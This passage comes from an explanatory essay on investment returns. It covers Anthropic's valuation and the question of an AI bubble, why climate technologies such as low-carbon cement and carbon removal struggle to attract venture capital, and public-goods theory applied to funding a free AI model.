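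When rivals cut prices, customers keep more of a model's value and investors get less. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion overall. Rolfes expects many business customers to stay even when a competitor has a slightly better model, because they have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into their own systems. If models become hard to tell apart, though, low prices could benefit almost everyone except the investors who funded the models.

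### What a $965 billion price assumed

In late May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Rolfes calculated how much money the company would have to make to justify that valuation.

The calculation depends on free cash flow, the cash a company has left after running costs, taxes and investment. Rolfes assumes that shareholders require a 12% annual return and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. Anthropic would then need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. Rolfes also assumes that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 40% to 50%. A mature company with that margin might keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, so Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

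The required-payoff formula gives nearly the same answer. If success were certain, the calculation would be:

$965 billion × 1.12^4 ÷ 1 = about $1.52 trillion

The company must be worth $1.52 trillion in 2030. An investor who requires a 12% annual return will pay about 11 times the cash a company generates in a year if that cash grows by 3% a year, because 1 ÷ (0.12 – 0.03) is about 11.1. To be worth $1.52 trillion, the company therefore has to generate about $137 billion a year, just above Rolfes's range.

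In Rolfes's pessimistic case, Anthropic's gross margin stays below 35% and the company is worth only $180 billion to $290 billion at 2026 values. If this case has a 30% chance of happening, the company would have to be worth about $1.28 trillion in the other 70% of cases to be worth $965 billion on average. That is equivalent to $2.0 trillion in 2030, which would take revenue of roughly $460 billion to $600 billion. An investor who saw a 30% risk of serious disappointment was therefore relying on something close to Rolfes's optimistic case, a value of $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, the rest of the time.

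Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow 50% to 60% a year from that rate to reach Rolfes's range in 2030. The company's first-day market value of $1.75 trillion is above the top of his optimistic case from June. Scaling up his figures to match that value gives 2030 revenue of about $630 billion to $820 billion, a range that includes the current annual sales of Walmart, the world's largest retailer. Reaching it would take growth of about 75% to 85% a year.

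Anthropic has grown much faster than that so far. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, and if revenue grew 47% a quarter, it would pass $820 billion a year in less than two years. But growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and Rolfes points out that no software company this large has sustained even the pace needed for $965 billion.

The profit margins he assumed look easier to reach. Rolfes estimated in June that computing would take 56 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, but by Tully's figures it took about 48 cents. Free cash flow in the first half of the year was about $3.45 billion, or 21% of revenue. It was that high partly because Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment, and that spending will rise because the company now plans to buy some of its own chips.

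Rolfes also objected in June that Anthropic had raised $126.8 billion without producing any cumulative free cash flow. The prospectus makes this less worrying. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion net. It will need the remaining cash, because by November its commitments, mostly for computing, came to about $895 billion, which Rijo says it will spend over the next two decades.

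OpenAI's investors are relying on fast growth too. Rolfes put its annual revenue run rate at $25 billion to $33 billion in June and its valuation at $852 billion. That is 26 to 34 times revenue, compared with about 20 times for Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence, a smaller AI lab, had no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion, so its investors can only be paying for a small chance of an enormous success.

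### Investors with other reasons to pay

Some of the largest backers of AI companies can gain even if their shares in those companies do badly. Rolfes writes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also sell it computing power. The EDU Ledger's *Universities Are Betting Big on AI* reports that Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia both joined OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026.

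Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back as sales, but the chips cost $3 billion to produce, so it has paid $3 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. It would break even if those shares lost 70% of their value. But this works only if the investment leads to extra sales. If the lab would have bought the chips anyway, or other customers were waiting for them, the chipmaker has paid the full $10 billion for the shares.

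Circular financing of this kind can make demand look stronger than it is. It also concentrates risk, because a supplier that has invested in its customer loses both the investment and future sales if the customer fails. Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes estimated that Amazon and Google might themselves provide 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. More recently, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of the company's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of that presumably comes from outside businesses that buy Claude through their usual cloud provider, so it should not all be counted as circular.

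Established companies may also invest in AI to protect their existing business. A search engine earns money from advertisements, and loses some of it when people ask a chatbot instead. Suppose a company expects to lose $20 billion a year in profit to AI if it does nothing, but $5 billion if it builds a good chatbot. The chatbot is then worth $15 billion a year to the company, even though its total profit falls. An independent fund would not count that benefit because it has no existing business to protect.

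It's hard to say how much AI spending comes from this fear, since executives have little reason to advertise it. Ordinary profit clearly mattered to Microsoft. It targeted a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to planning documents from early 2023 that emerged in court (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026).

Index funds must buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, and they hold each company roughly in proportion to the value of its shares available for trading. Anthropic and SpaceX had not joined the S&P 500 when Anthropic floated, so funds tracking that index did not yet have to buy either. If Anthropic joins, their first purchases might be smaller than a $1.75 trillion valuation suggests, because the shares it sold were only about 5% of the company. Early investors may pay a little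 more if they expect that index funds will have to buy later, but index funds can't explain why anyone backed AI start-ups years ago.

### Is AI a bubble?

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system. Its Financial Stability Report described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. When a venture fund loses money on a start-up, the losses fall mostly on the fund's backers, but when a heavily indebted company fails, its lenders may have to cut back on other loans, including loans to businesses unrelated to AI.

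The argument for a bubble rests largely on how much revenue data centres need to earn. The five large technology companies planned at least $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Tully says chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. If the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last twenty and the owners want a 10% annual return, they need to earn about $164 billion a year after running costs, or about $330 billion in revenue if running costs take half of it. That would pay for only the 2026 spending, and another $700 billion in 2027 would require roughly as much revenue again.

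Anthropic and OpenAI together had annual revenue of perhaps $100 billion in mid-2026, and they need some of that for staff and other expenses. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the five companies also use their data centres for advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, and sell computing to thousands of other customers. If the chips stayed useful for eight years, the owners would need about $121 billion a year after running costs instead of $164 billion.

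People who doubt that AI is a bubble can point to real customers and, increasingly, real profits. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. Its reported losses for the same six months were $80.7 billion, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss to the company, even though it didn't pay the money to anyone.

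This is good evidence that businesses want the product, but not that the shares are worth $1.75 trillion. A company can have excellent sales and still lose money for shareholders who bought at a price that only higher sales would justify. If Anthropic turned out to be worth $550 billion to $875 billion, the range Rolfes calculated in his middle case, it would still be one of the most valuable companies ever built, but someone who bought at the first-day closing price would have lost between half and about two-thirds of their money.

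Anthropic's results over the next few years should help settle the question. If revenue keeps growing by more than 75% a year and margins hold up as prices fall, the price in November 2026 may look reasonable. The clearest warning sign would be growth falling well below that rate while the company still had to pay for computing capacity it no longer needed. Circular deals would then make matters worse, because suppliers would lose sales and write down their investments at the same time.

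### Expected and realised returns

An investment with a one-in-ten chance of returning fifty times the stake has a very high expected return, even though it loses everything nine times out of ten. Returns also depend on the price investors pay. As confidence in a company grows, its price rises, and new shareholders can expect to gain less from the same success. If Anthropic is worth $3 trillion in 2030, investors who bought at a valuation of $965 billion will have earned about 33% a year, while those who bought at $1.75 trillion will have earned about 14%, ignoring any new shares the company issues.

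The University of Michigan made a famous early bet on OpenAI, investing $20 million before Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product. Court documents list a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion, which would be a hundredfold gain, or about 93% a year over seven years. In May 2026 this was still an estimate of what the stake would fetch when OpenAI went public, not money the university had already made, according to the Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer*. The EDU Ledger adds that the figure may be a placeholder and that the final amount could be higher. The figure matches the limit OpenAI placed on its first investors' profits in 2019, which was 100 times their investment.

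Few investors could have expected to do as well as Michigan. It was one of a handful of early backers of a company that later became one of the most valuable in the world, and endowments that put $20 million into less successful laboratories get little coverage. Michigan risked only about 0.1% of its endowment. American university endowments returned about 7.7% on average in the 2025 financial year. Much of what the best performers reported came from higher valuations of private companies whose shares they had not yet sold.

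Universities with large AI investments can have very different returns from one year to the next. Michigan, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were among the most exposed to AI and led the country in endowment returns in 2025. The following year, Stanford's endowment returned 31.7% and MIT's 10.3%, according to Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally*.

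## Why do many climate technologies promise investors less?

Venture investors accept a high risk of failure on AI companies because one success can repay a whole fund. Few climate companies can return that much. A solar farm earns a steady single-digit return, which suits a bank or a pension fund but is far too little for a venture fund. A new way of making cement can be as risky as an AI start-up, but even if it works, the company has to sell its cement at roughly the same price as its competitors.

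### Benefits that nobody pays for

Suppose a new process makes cement with much lower carbon dioxide emissions, but each tonne costs $40 more than ordinary cement. The two products are equally strong, so most builders will buy the cheaper one. If each tonne of the new cement avoids half a tonne of carbon dioxide, a builder who chose it would pay $80 per tonne of avoided emissions, almost entirely for other people's benefit.

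A carbon tax of $80 a tonne would close the gap. Where emitters pay less, the company needs a subsidy or customers willing to pay extra.

AI developers also create benefits they can't charge for, but a business will pay for a good programming tool because it gets much of the benefit itself, in work done faster. A builder who buys low-carbon cement gets the same cement as before, and the benefit of lower emissions goes mostly to other people.

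### Competing on price

Electricity, steel, cement and fuel are commodities, so buyers treat different suppliers' products as interchangeable and choose mainly by price. A solar farm, for example, sells the same electricity as a coal plant. In *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, van den Heuvel and Popp (2022) explain that companies in other fields have more protection from competition. Users find it hard to leave an established digital network, patents stop rivals from copying a new drug, and an electric car maker can at least build a brand.

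A start-up with a cheaper process can still make money if its costs stay below its competitors', but that is hard when their costs are falling too. PV Tech's *BNEF*, an article on work by the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that manufacturers were selling solar modules at or below the cost of making them, and that overcapacity in China had helped push down battery prices. Low module prices hurt investors in module factories, even though they help solar farm developers.

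### A solar farm and a cement plant

Solar farms cost an average of $667 per kilowatt to build in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. A 100-megawatt farm would therefore cost about $67 million. Suppose it produces 149,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year for 25 years and costs $1.3 million a year to run. Lenders put up two-thirds of the money at 5% interest and shareholders put up the rest for an 8% return, so the average cost of capital is 6%. The price the owners need is:

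price per MWh = (construction cost × yearly repayment rate + yearly running costs) ÷ yearly output

At 6% over 25 years, the owners must pay investors 7.82% of the original investment each year, or about $5.2 million. Adding running costs brings the total to about $44 per MWh, which analysts call the levelised cost of electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs 2025* (2026) also gives $44 as the world average for solar power in 2025.

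If the cost of capital rises by two points to 8%, the repayment rate becomes 9.37% and the owners need about $51 per MWh, 16% more than before. The owners of a gas plant spend much of their money later, on fuel. If construction accounts for a third of a gas plant's levelised cost, the same two-point rise adds only about 7%. Higher interest rates therefore raise the cost of solar power more than that of gas power. In 2025 the average cost of building a solar farm fell by 6%, but the levelised cost barely changed, which IRENA attributes to a higher cost of capital and slightly lower output.

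Suppose the first full-size plant for the new cement process costs $1 billion and would make a million tonnes a year. The engineers think it has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it will earn $100 million a year, after running costs, for 25 years. If it doesn't, it will earn nothing.

| | Solar farm | First cement plant |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $67 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly income after running costs, if it works | $5.2 million | $100 million |
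| Yearly return if it works | 6% | 8.8% |
| Chance that it works | Nearly certain | 60% |
| Average yearly return | About 6% | 3.4% |
| Likely sources of money | Banks, pension funds, insurers, utilities | Governments, cement companies, donors |

Lenders like the solar farm because its income after running costs could fall by almost 40% and still cover the loan payments. They won't lend to the cement plant because it is far too likely to fail.

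Venture funds can accept a 40% chance of failure, but the cement plant would earn too little even if it succeeded. To average 20% a year despite that risk, a fund would need its $1 billion to become about $10 billion after ten years if the process works, but a plant that earns $100 million a year is worth only about $1 billion. Most funds also couldn't afford the plant, since a $500 million fund that backs 20 companies has about $25 million for each. Venture capital can pay for the laboratory work and perhaps a pilot plant, but the full-size plant needs another source of money.

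Slow construction also raises the amount a plant must pay back. If it takes six years to build instead of three, an investor who wants 8% a year needs 26% more money at the end, and one who wants 20% needs 73% more.

### Who pays for the first plant?

The first cement plant might be worth building for what its builder learns. If later plants cost $600 million and earn the same $100 million a year, they return about 16%. But the company that paid for the first plant can't keep all the gain. Once rivals know the process works, they can hire some of the engineers and develop their own versions, and competition will lower the price of cement. Patents slow rivals but don't always stop them. Each cement maker therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first.

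This problem affects much of the effort to stop warming. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2025* (2025) estimates that about 35% of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero depend on technologies not yet demonstrated at commercial scale. The agency tracks 580 demonstration projects planned to be running by 2030. Governments and companies have set aside about $60 billion for them, but most had not reached a final investment decision, when backers commit to building. Heavy industry and transport accounted for only 17% of the funding for projects already under construction.

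Governments help, but often with much less money than a first plant needs. In van den Heuvel and Popp's American data, clean energy start-ups that received public money after their first main venture round got an average of $15.4 million, or 1.5% of the cost of the cement plant.

A company can also fail at this stage with plenty of money. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, raised more than $10 billion in equity, loans and public support to compete with Asian manufacturers. It had trouble increasing output at its first large factory while planning others in Germany and Canada. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. The main risk was manufacturing rather than science, because other companies had been mass-producing lithium-ion batteries for decades. Northvolt ran out of money before it learned to make them as well and as cheaply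 as those experienced rivals.

### The boom of 2006 to 2011

Silicon Valley has already tried to fund clean technology on a large scale. In 2007 John Doerr, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, said it could be "the biggest economic opportunity of the 21st century". Oil and gas prices were rising, and governments were offering new subsidies. Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley Cleantech Don't Mix* reports that venture investors put $123 million into first rounds for 16 companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into more than 100 in 2008. After 2009 they backed barely 25 new companies a year.

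Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean technology from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). The researchers used public data to compare clean technology start-ups with those in software and medical technology. They selected companies that raised their first main venture round, called Series A, in those years and followed them until the end of 2014.

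Start-ups in the three fields had raised similar amounts at similar ages, but the clean technology companies did worst. Of those that raised their Series A after 2007, more than 90% returned less than investors had put in. The companies from 2010 had an average return of 45% a year, but almost entirely because of Nest, a maker of smart thermostats that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Without Nest, the return was –23%.

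Results varied a great deal by type of company. For each dollar that Series A investors put in:

| Type of clean technology company | Money returned per dollar |
|---|---|
| Software, including smart devices | About $3.50 |
| Building or financing projects with proven technology | About 25 cents |
| Other, such as recycling and energy advice | About 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals or processes | About 17 cents |
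| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |

Solyndra, which made solar tubes from a thin film instead of ordinary silicon, became the best-known climate technology failure. It went bankrupt despite about $500 million in federal loan guarantees. Better Place raised nearly $1 billion for electric cars and a charging network, and also went bankrupt.

Gaddy and colleagues think most of these companies would have been poor venture investments even without the damage from cheap Chinese solar panels, falling gas prices and the 2008 financial crisis. Turning new science into a product took longer than the three to five years investors preferred to wait. Companies also had to build factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars while still developing the technology, and then sell into commodity markets with very thin margins.

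Clean technology start-ups also had few potential buyers. Utilities and industrial firms were wary of risky start-ups and unwilling to pay much for future growth. Medical start-ups need a lot of money and time too, but large drug companies often buy them before their drugs are approved. About 6% of the medical companies found a buyer on good terms, compared with fewer than 4% of the clean technology companies.

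The exact losses depend on several assumptions. About 90% of the companies in the data had neither closed nor given investors a payout, and Gaddy and colleagues counted any of these that had gone three years without new funding as worth nothing. They also assumed that Series A investors owned 12% of each company at the end. Because they used the same rules for all three fields, the comparison between fields is more reliable than the totals. The study's date range excludes Tesla, which raised its Series A in 2004 and, on the same assumptions, returned about 26 times the money invested when it listed in 2010.

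### Was it the cost of factories or a lack of customers?

Van den Heuvel and Popp doubt that expensive factories and long waits were the main problem. Their data cover about 149,000 American start-ups founded between 2000 and 2020 in clean energy, electric vehicles, digital technology and biotechnology.

Some clean energy companies have a digital product, such as software for managing batteries. The successful ones raised about $50 million between Series A and their sale or listing, compared with $94 million for other clean energy companies. If the need for capital were the main obstacle, the digital companies should have kept doing well. They did well at first, which agrees with the earlier study, but those that raised their Series A after 2014 were no more likely to reach a sale or listing than other clean energy companies. Biotechnology companies remained popular with investors throughout,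 even though they raised $80 million on average.

The researchers then checked whether investors were missing good opportunities in clean energy. If the field were short of money, investors could back only the most promising companies, and those should do much better than companies without venture funding. Among digital technology start-ups founded between 2003 and 2016, those with venture funding were 39 percentage points more likely to be sold or listed on a stock exchange than those without it. The difference was 28 points in biotechnology but only 11 in non-digital clean energy, where it almost vanished for companies founded after 2009.

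Very large returns were also rarer in clean energy. About 1.6% of clean energy companies with Series A funding returned at least ten times the investors' money, compared with 2.1% in digital technology and 2.6% in biotechnology. The best clean energy investment, the software company Opower, returned 56 times the money, while Facebook returned 832 times.

Van den Heuvel and Popp conclude that demand for clean energy was too low, mainly because polluters didn't have to pay for the damage they caused, and that profits were too thin. This leads to different advice from that of Gaddy and colleagues, who wanted more patient investors, such as the group of billionaires Bill Gates had gathered, along with more government research and help from large companies. If the problem is demand, patient investors will still find few customers.

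I don't think the later study rules out a shortage of money for first plants. Its figures for capital needs include only companies that were eventually sold or listed, so they leave out any that failed because they couldn't pay for a factory. A start-up that raised its Series A easily but ran out of money before building its first plant would also count as a bad choice by its investors, even though the problem was a lack of later funding. But demand clearly matters too, since in the cement example even patient investors would earn an average of only 3.4% a year, compared with almost 7% if buyers paid $40 a tonne more.

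### When governments change course

Demand for clean technology often depends on laws that can change. Van den Heuvel and Popp tested this using the January 2010 Senate election in Massachusetts, which the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won. His victory left the Democrats without enough votes to overcome a filibuster and made Congress very unlikely to pass a limit on carbon emissions.

Clean energy companies made up 4.9% of the start-ups raising their first Series A in the nine months before Brown's victory, and 3.7% in the nine months after. Investors also seem to have become choosier, because the companies they backed after the election did better. But the test included only 34 clean energy companies, and the failure of the Copenhagen climate summit a month before the election may also have discouraged investors.

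American policy changed again in 2025, when Congress ended tax credits early for new wind and solar projects that missed the deadlines described earlier. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, solar developers could claim a credit worth 30% of construction costs, and *Build Public Renewables, Again*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, notes that Congress had extended this support through 2032. For the $67 million solar farm, the credit would be worth about $20 million and would lower the price the owners need from $44 to $33 per MWh. Losing it would raise that price by almost a third, twice the effect of a two-point rise in the cost of capital.

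American solar farms can cost much more than this example. pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026) gives a range of $40 to $98 per MWh without subsidies, up from $38 to $78 a year earlier. Projects near the top of the range will have the most difficulty without the credit.

Uncertainty can delay projects even before a law changes. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group critical of renewables, reported in 2025 that solar and wind developers were postponing or cancelling projects until they knew what would happen to tax credits and tariffs. By waiting a few months, a developer could avoid building a farm that lost money.

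Congress was more lenient with some technologies. Battery storage kept its tax credit through 2033, according to Lazard, though with new restrictions on foreign suppliers. But such a credit is worth less to a project that takes years to build, because the policy could change before the project opens. An investor deciding in late 2026 whether to fund a cement plant that will open in 2033 has to allow for two presidential elections before the plant earns anything.

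### Christophers's case against relying on the market

The geographer Brett Christophers thinks private investors will build too little solar and wind power even though it is now cheap. In his book *The Price Is Wrong* (2024), he argues that developers care about profit, and that low costs don't guarantee it. In *Are markets the right tool for decarbonizing*, an interview with the journalist David Roberts, he says renewable projects typically return 5% to 8% a year, while large oil and gas companies want at least 15%.

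His main explanation is competition. When turbines get cheaper, every developer saves money. Governments often award electricity contracts to the lowest bidder, so developers lower their bids until they make just enough profit to go ahead. Customers get cheaper power, and developers earn no more than before.

Wholesale electricity markets can reduce profits further. *Build Public Renewables, Again* gives an example in which customers need 500 megawatts for an hour. One generator offers 250 megawatts at $5 per MWh, a second 100 at $15, a third 150 at $40 and a fourth 200 at $60. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays every generator it accepts the price of the last accepted offer, $40 per MWh.

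A 200-megawatt solar farm then opens. It has no fuel to buy, so its owner offers power at $0. The grid operator no longer needs the third generator, and the price falls to $15. The solar farm earns $3,000 an hour instead of the $8,000 its owner might have expected at the old price. A second solar farm of the same size would lower the price to $5, and each would earn $1,000 an hour. Solar farms in one region all produce most of their power around midday, so each new one can reduce what the others earn.

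Electricity prices also swing widely, which worries banks. Developers usually borrow 60% to 90% of a project's cost, and banks want to know how the developers will repay them. A gas plant has some protection, because electricity prices often fall when gas gets cheaper, which also lowers the plant's fuel costs. A solar farm's costs are mostly loan payments, which stay the same when electricity prices fall. Christophers quotes a banker who charges three times as much to take on the risk of market prices. Most developers therefore need a long contract at a fixed price from a government or a large company such as Amazon. Few companies can offer such a contract, and those that can are able to bargain hard.

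Although many climate technologies promise investors less, financing for renewable energy projects rose 22% in 2025 to $685.9 billion, according to Grant Thornton's *Renewable Energy Cost of Capital Survey* (2026). Christophers argues that most of the growth in investment depends on government support. He says China accounted for 80% of the worldwide increase in 2023, and that state-owned companies build nearly all of the country's wind farms.

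A more serious problem for Christophers's argument is that a 5% to 8% return may be enough. It is close to the 6.04% cost of capital that NYU Stern estimates for listed renewable energy companies, and pension funds and insurers are often happy with a modest, steady income. Christophers himself says in Wood Mackenzie's *Are low profits to blame for energy transition lagging* that returns are low because "there's too much money chasing too few projects". If so, too few projects are ready to build, and faster permits and grid connections might help more than higher profits. His best answer is that a 6% return looked attractive when interest rates were near zero but looks much worse when a bank deposit pays 5%.

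The American experience also complicates Christophers's argument. Wind and solar power have grown especially fast in Texas, where the electricity market is competitive and very volatile, and much more slowly in many states where regulators set steadier prices. *Build Public Renewables, Again* suggests that breaking up the electricity monopolies gave independent developers fair access to the grid and created utilities that had to buy power from someone else. Tax credits and contracts with technology companies then protected many developers from low market prices. The article still supports his call for more public ownership.

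Batteries may solve part of the problem by storing midday power for the evening, when it sells for more. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'* reports that solar farms with enough storage could supply power around the clock for $54 to $82 per MWh in sunny regions in 2025. Christophers told Roberts that he had not studied storage closely, but that a manager at a New York utility expected it to have the same trouble with profits. That seems plausible, because batteries profit from the gap between midday and evening prices, and each new battery narrows that gap.

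Fixed-price contracts are a more direct remedy, and Christophers approves of them. Britain's contracts for difference pay renewable generators a set price whatever happens in the market, which protects investors from price risk, according to UKERC, a British energy research centre. Uppsala University's *The market will not solve the climate crisis* (2025) reports that Christophers would still prefer the state to direct the transition and do more of the investing itself, because he thinks only governments can spend enough each year. His argument is convincing for projects that must sell at market prices, but weaker as a general claim about solar and wind power, since developers with a reliable contract can usually find investors.

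### Cheap solar power and unsold carbon removal

Solar and wind power can now compete on price in much of the world. According to IRENA, more than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel alternative. Their owners don't need customers who care about the climate, though they may still need a fixed price, a grid connection and a low cost of capital.

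Low-carbon cement, steel and aviation fuel are ordinary products, but they often cost more than the conventional versions. The IEA expects the market for near-zero emissions materials to exceed $25 billion by 2035 under current policies. That is large enough to support some successful companies, but it is a small part of world spending on cement and steel.

Companies that remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it underground have a harder time winning customers than solar companies do. A solar company can undercut coal, but a carbon removal company's potential customers can leave the gas in the air for free. Halving the cost of removal would make it easier to sell to people who already wanted it, but wouldn't give anyone else a reason to buy. A company could sell some of the gas to drinks makers instead of storing it, but that gas would soon return to the air.

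Investors have still backed carbon removal. The IEA reports that by 2024, entrepreneurs had founded 140 start-ups to try 13 methods. They and others had spent $4.8 billion, most of it on filtering carbon dioxide from the air and on burning plant material for energy while capturing the emissions. EERA, an alliance of European energy research institutes, notes that the combined share of energy venture capital going to carbon removal, critical minerals, geothermal energy, cleaner industry and nuclear power grew from 5% to more than 30% in ten years.

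Much of the private money for carbon removal depends on sales of carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their emissions. Few of these companies are legally required to pay for removal, so most can stop when profits fall or their priorities change. Anyone who finances a plant with a 20-year life is betting that companies will keep buying credits or that governments will eventually require someone to pay for removal.

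## Why does a project with no financial payoff raise so little?

A carbon removal company can sell credits to a few willing buyers, but developers who build a large AI model for safety and then give it away have nothing to sell. They must ask people to pay for something they could have for free. Economists studied this problem long before AI, and their explanation doesn't require investors to be greedy or short-sighted. Even if everyone wants the model and agrees that it is worth the cost, each possible funder may do better by keeping the money.

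### How much of a public good is enough?

A shopper buys bread until another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. Their neighbours' appetites don't matter, because the neighbours won't eat that loaf. A street lamp serves every household on the street, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson turned this into a general condition. Society should keep providing a public good until:

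sum of everyone's marginal benefits = marginal cost

A marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to one person, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to provide.

In the earlier example, a lamp costs $1,500 and each of twenty households values the first one at $100. Suppose each household values a second lamp at $80 and a third at $50. The second lamp brings $1,600 of benefit, so it is worth building, but the third brings only $1,000, so the street should have two lamps.

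The economists Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen reached the same condition before Samuelson, according to Bergstrom's lecture notes, *Allocation and Distribution* (2002). Samuelson made it clear that the efficient amount of a public good can depend on who has the money. In one of Bergstrom's examples, Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does, so the efficient amount rises as Claude gets richer.

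### What people give voluntarily

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who each decide how much to give, taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. Under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one outcome in which nobody wants to change their gift.

Suppose everyone has $100 and will give another dollar only while the shared fund holds less than they have left for themselves. Someone living alone gives $50. Two people give $33.33 each, because the fund then holds $66.67, the same amount each has left. The last column of the table shows the total that would satisfy Samuelson's condition.

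| People | Each gives | Total given | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $100 |
| 10 | $9.09 | $90.91 | $500 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $99.90 | $50,000 |

The voluntary total never reaches $100, however many people join. The best total keeps growing, because each dollar benefits more people.

The theory also has consequences that startled economists at the time, according to *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007). If the government taxes the two people $10 each and puts the money in the fund, they each give $10 less and the total stays at $66.67. Moving $20 from one person to the other doesn't change the total either. But if one has $160 and the other $40, the poorer person gives nothing and the richer one gives $80, so the fund is larger than when their incomes were equal.

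The theory that people give only out of narrow self-interest predicts that, in a large population, only the richest person gives anything, according to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this research by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020). They credit the result to Andreoni (1988), whose *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* showed that the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Andreoni took this as evidence against the theory, since it doesn't match even the broadest facts about charity. Real donors must have other motives, so the theory is more useful for showing how little people would give out of self-interest alone than for predicting what a charity will raise.

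### A $10 billion model for 1,000 institutions

Suppose a public-benefit model costs $10 billion and is worth $20 million to each of 1,000 institutions, such as universities, hospitals and companies, or $20 billion in total. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $10 million and come out $10 million ahead.

Suppose one institution decides alone, and the model's benefits grow in proportion to its budget. Each dollar the institution gives is worth $2 to the world, but the institution receives only a thousandth of that, or $0.002. If it gives $10 million, it gets $20,000 of benefit, while the other 999 institutions share nearly $20 million. It loses $9.98 million whether or not the others contribute, so it would save that much by pulling out even if all of them had paid.

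A gift pays for itself only if:

giver's share of the benefit × total benefit per dollar ≥ 1

If each dollar produces $2 of benefit, a funder would need to receive half of the benefit to break even. An institution that receives a thousandth of the benefit would need each dollar to produce $1,000, so the model would have to be worth $10 trillion.

Large models may not be divisible in this way, because half a training run could be nearly useless. If the project needs the full $10 billion, a $10 million gift is worth $20 million to the giver if it completes the budget, and nothing otherwise. The institution should then give only if it sees at least an even chance that its gift will complete the budget. With 1,000 possible funders, that is unlikely, because the others will probably either fall more than $10 million short or raise the full amount without it.

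Funders get much more back when they have a claim on the profits. Suppose the developer keeps the model private and charges each institution $15 million for access. An institution can no longer get the $20 million benefit without paying, so it pays. The developer takes in $15 billion and, ignoring running costs, an investor gets back $1.50 for each dollar. The model is still worth $20 billion to the world, but the investor gets back 750 times as much per dollar as the donor did.

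Investors might still refuse. If they want 20% a year, a 50% gain is enough only if it arrives within a little over two years. And if the model had only a one-in-ten chance of working, no price customers would accept would be high enough. They would pay at most $20 billion in total, while the ten-year venture described earlier needed about $620 billion.

Charging for access also excludes some institutions that would benefit. A school that would gain $1 million from the model won't pay $15 million for it, even though letting the school use it might cost very little. The developer can also charge only for benefits it can withhold. If the model makes an AI disaster less likely, institutions that don't subscribe are safer too.

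### Why ordinary innovators still invest

Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep, on average, only about 2.2% of the value they create. That share can still justify an investment when the benefit is very large. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a better industrial pump that is worth $10 billion to society. At 2.2%, the company keeps $220 million. If its cost of capital is 10% a year, the investment pays off as long as the money arrives within about eight years.

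A pure public good gives its funders no such share. Even if the free model were worth $20 trillion instead of $20 billion, they would still make no profit. Nordhaus's average may also overstate how well innovation is rewarded, because it covers only innovations that somebody made, and ideas that nobody could charge for are often never developed.

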